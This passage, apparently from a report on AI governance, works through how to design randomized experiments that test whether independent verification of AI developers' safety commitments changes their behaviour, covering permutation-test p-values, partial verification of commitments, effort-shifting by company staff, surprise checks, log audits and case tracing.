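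One unusual company can undo such a result. If the verified developers had 2, 3, 4 and 9 departures and the others had 5, 6, 7 and 8, the p-value would be 12/70, or about 0.17, even though three of the four verified developers had fewer departures than every unverified one.

The draw also determines how strong the evidence can be:

| Draw | Possible draws | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
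| Four of eight developers | 70 | 0.014 |
| Four of eight, with the two largest in different groups | 40 | 0.025 |
| One from each of four matched pairs | 16 | 0.063 |
| Three of six developers | 20 | 0.05 |

Matching all eight developers in pairs would make the groups most alike, but even a perfect result would then miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Requiring only that the two largest developers be in different groups seems a better compromise. With six developers instead of eight, a perfect result would only just reach the threshold.

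A yes-or-no outcome makes an effect much harder to detect. Suppose the researchers record only whether each developer released a model before finishing the required tests, and verification cuts the chance of an early release from 80% to 20%. With eight developers, the result reaches the 5% threshold only if all four unverified developers release early and none of the verified ones does. The chance of that is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the study would usually miss even this very large effect. Counting departures or tests uses more of the available information.

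Adding many small developers that nobody verifies would help less than it seems to, because the reliability of a common statistical test depends on the number of treated units (here, verified developers), not their share of the total. Alvarez and colleagues simulated studies with 100 untreated units in which the treatment had no effect. The test should have given a false alarm 5% of the time, but it gave one 15% of the time with five treated units and 84% of the time with one.

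Counting the possible draws avoids this problem, but the p-value is exact only if the organisers drew lots. Zhu used the same kind of test to see whether developers that list their changes leave fewer changes unannounced than those that describe them in prose. He had eight revisions, three of them described in prose, so there were 56 possible arrangements, and the p-value was 0.13. But developers chose how to describe their changes, and two of them supplied two revisions each, so even a much smaller p-value would not have shown that lists make developers more open.

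The test also checks only whether the treatment had no effect on anyone. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains that the average effect may matter more. If verification made two developers much better and two much worse, the average effect could be zero even though verification had clearly changed conduct. Hagemann (2019), in *Permutation inference with a finite number of heterogeneous clusters*, developed a version that tests the average effect and allows some groups to vary much more than others. It performs well with at least four treated groups and a similar number of untreated ones, but it needs many observations from each.

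### Checking only some commitments

Researchers can learn more from the same eight developers by verifying only part of each framework. The earlier versions that Zhu compared contained between 17 and 73 commitments. Suppose each developer has 40 commitments that an auditor can test. The researchers divide each developer's commitments into two similar sets of 20 and toss a coin to decide which set the verifier will check. A year later, the final audit covers all 40.

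This design compares each developer with itself, so lasting differences between companies don't affect the result. If the two sets contain a similar mix of subjects, a new law or incident will usually affect both. With eight developers, the coin tosses have 2⁸ = 256 possible results, so the smallest one-sided p-value is 1/256, or about 0.004. With six developers it is 1/64, or about 0.016, compared with 0.05 when the lottery decides between whole companies.

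Researchers could even run the experiment within a single company by drawing lots to decide which of its commitments are verified. If the company had 40 commitments, there would be about 138 billion ways to choose 20 of them. The result would apply only to that company.

The danger is that staff may move their effort to the commitments that the verifier checks. Suppose a developer would break 12 of its 40 commitments without verification, six in each set. Three very different responses are possible:

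| Response | Broken in the checked set | Broken in the unchecked set | Apparent benefit | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff improve only the checked set | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Staff move effort from the unchecked set to the checked one | 2 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Staff improve everything | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

Comparing a company's verified and unverified commitments can show a large benefit when the company has only moved effort from one set to the other, and no benefit when verification has improved both sets equally. A company could realistically move effort this way if the same safety team handles both sets and has no spare time. Researchers could keep all of a team's commitments in one set, but managers could still move people or money between teams.

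To detect such shifts, the study needs some developers without any verification. If these developers break about six commitments in each set while the verified developers break ten in the unchecked set, the verified developers have probably moved effort away from the unchecked commitments. This comparison again covers only a few companies, so it could reveal a large shift but not a small one.

It also matters whether staff know which commitments the verifier will check. If they don't, they have a reason to keep all of them, and the difference between checked and unchecked commitments may disappear. Telling them makes it possible to measure the effect of checking, but also encourages them to neglect the unchecked commitments. Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria protected against gaming, which is sensible for ordinary audits, where the aim is better conduct. An experiment, however,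 may have to reveal which commitments will be checked.

### Unannounced checks and old logs

A second team could repeat a random sample of a developer's safety tests without warning, as the engineers did with the auditors' readings in Gujarat. This would mainly show whether the first verifier's report was accurate. To learn whether such checks change what developers do, one would have to compare developers that faced them with others that didn't.

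A reviewer can also use system logs to check dates chosen at random after they have passed. Suppose a rule requires approval before staff use a new model, and the developer receives a month's notice of its yearly review. According to the logs, staff got approval for 95% of new models in the month before the review and 70% in the other eleven. A reviewer who looked only at that month would report 95%, although the rate for the whole year would be about 72% if the number of new models were the same every month.

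If the researchers picked the month at random, the jump would be good evidence that the notice changed what staff did, and would also show that the improvement was temporary. If the developer picked the month, it might have chosen a quiet period when the rule was easy to follow. Either way, the researchers would need to know that nobody had altered the logs.

### Tracing a decision to a finding

Unlike a count of departures, case studies can show how a review changes a decision. A researcher would look for a plan dated before the reviewer's finding, the discussion that followed the finding, and the change itself, then ask whether something else could explain the change.

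Some other AI audits have led to encouraging changes. *AI auditing* (2024), a review of the field, credits Gender Shades with meaningful improvements to systems in use. Gender Shades studied commercial software that guesses people's gender from their faces. Another audit led to the withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures for training AI. But the review also found that the impact of data audits was often unclear, and we can't tell from famous successes how often audits change nothing.

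The researcher should therefore follow every finding, including those that were forgotten. Suppose verifiers report 40 problems in a year and the developers fix 26 of them. If the developers had already planned 11 of those repairs, and another six followed a new law or an incident on the same subject, the verifiers probably caused the remaining nine. They may also have sped up some of the other 17.

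Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making commitments, partly to clarify whether the commitments changed what they did. A company writing afterwards has an incentive to exaggerate the change. It would be better if each developer gave its repair plans to an outsider before the review begins, so that researchers could compare them with what happened later.

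### Getting developers to take part

Developers would have to agree to the final audit before lots were drawn. If those that had to wait could then leave, the remaining group would again consist of volunteers. A government could prevent this by making audits compulsory and drawing lots to decide who goes first.

There are too few qualified evaluators to examine every leading developer thoroughly at once, so some will probably have to wait even without the experiment. This weakens the objection that leaving half of them unverified for a year would be reckless. The organisers could reduce the risk by verifying the two developers with the most dangerous models immediately and drawing lots among the other six. But then only a perfect result would reach the 5% threshold, and the organisers would learn little about how verification affects the two developers that matter most.

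The final audit would also cost money without directly benefiting the developers. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of audit quality. The same funders could pay for the final audit. Insurers would have a commercial reason to do so, since they need to know whether a verified developer deserves a lower premium.
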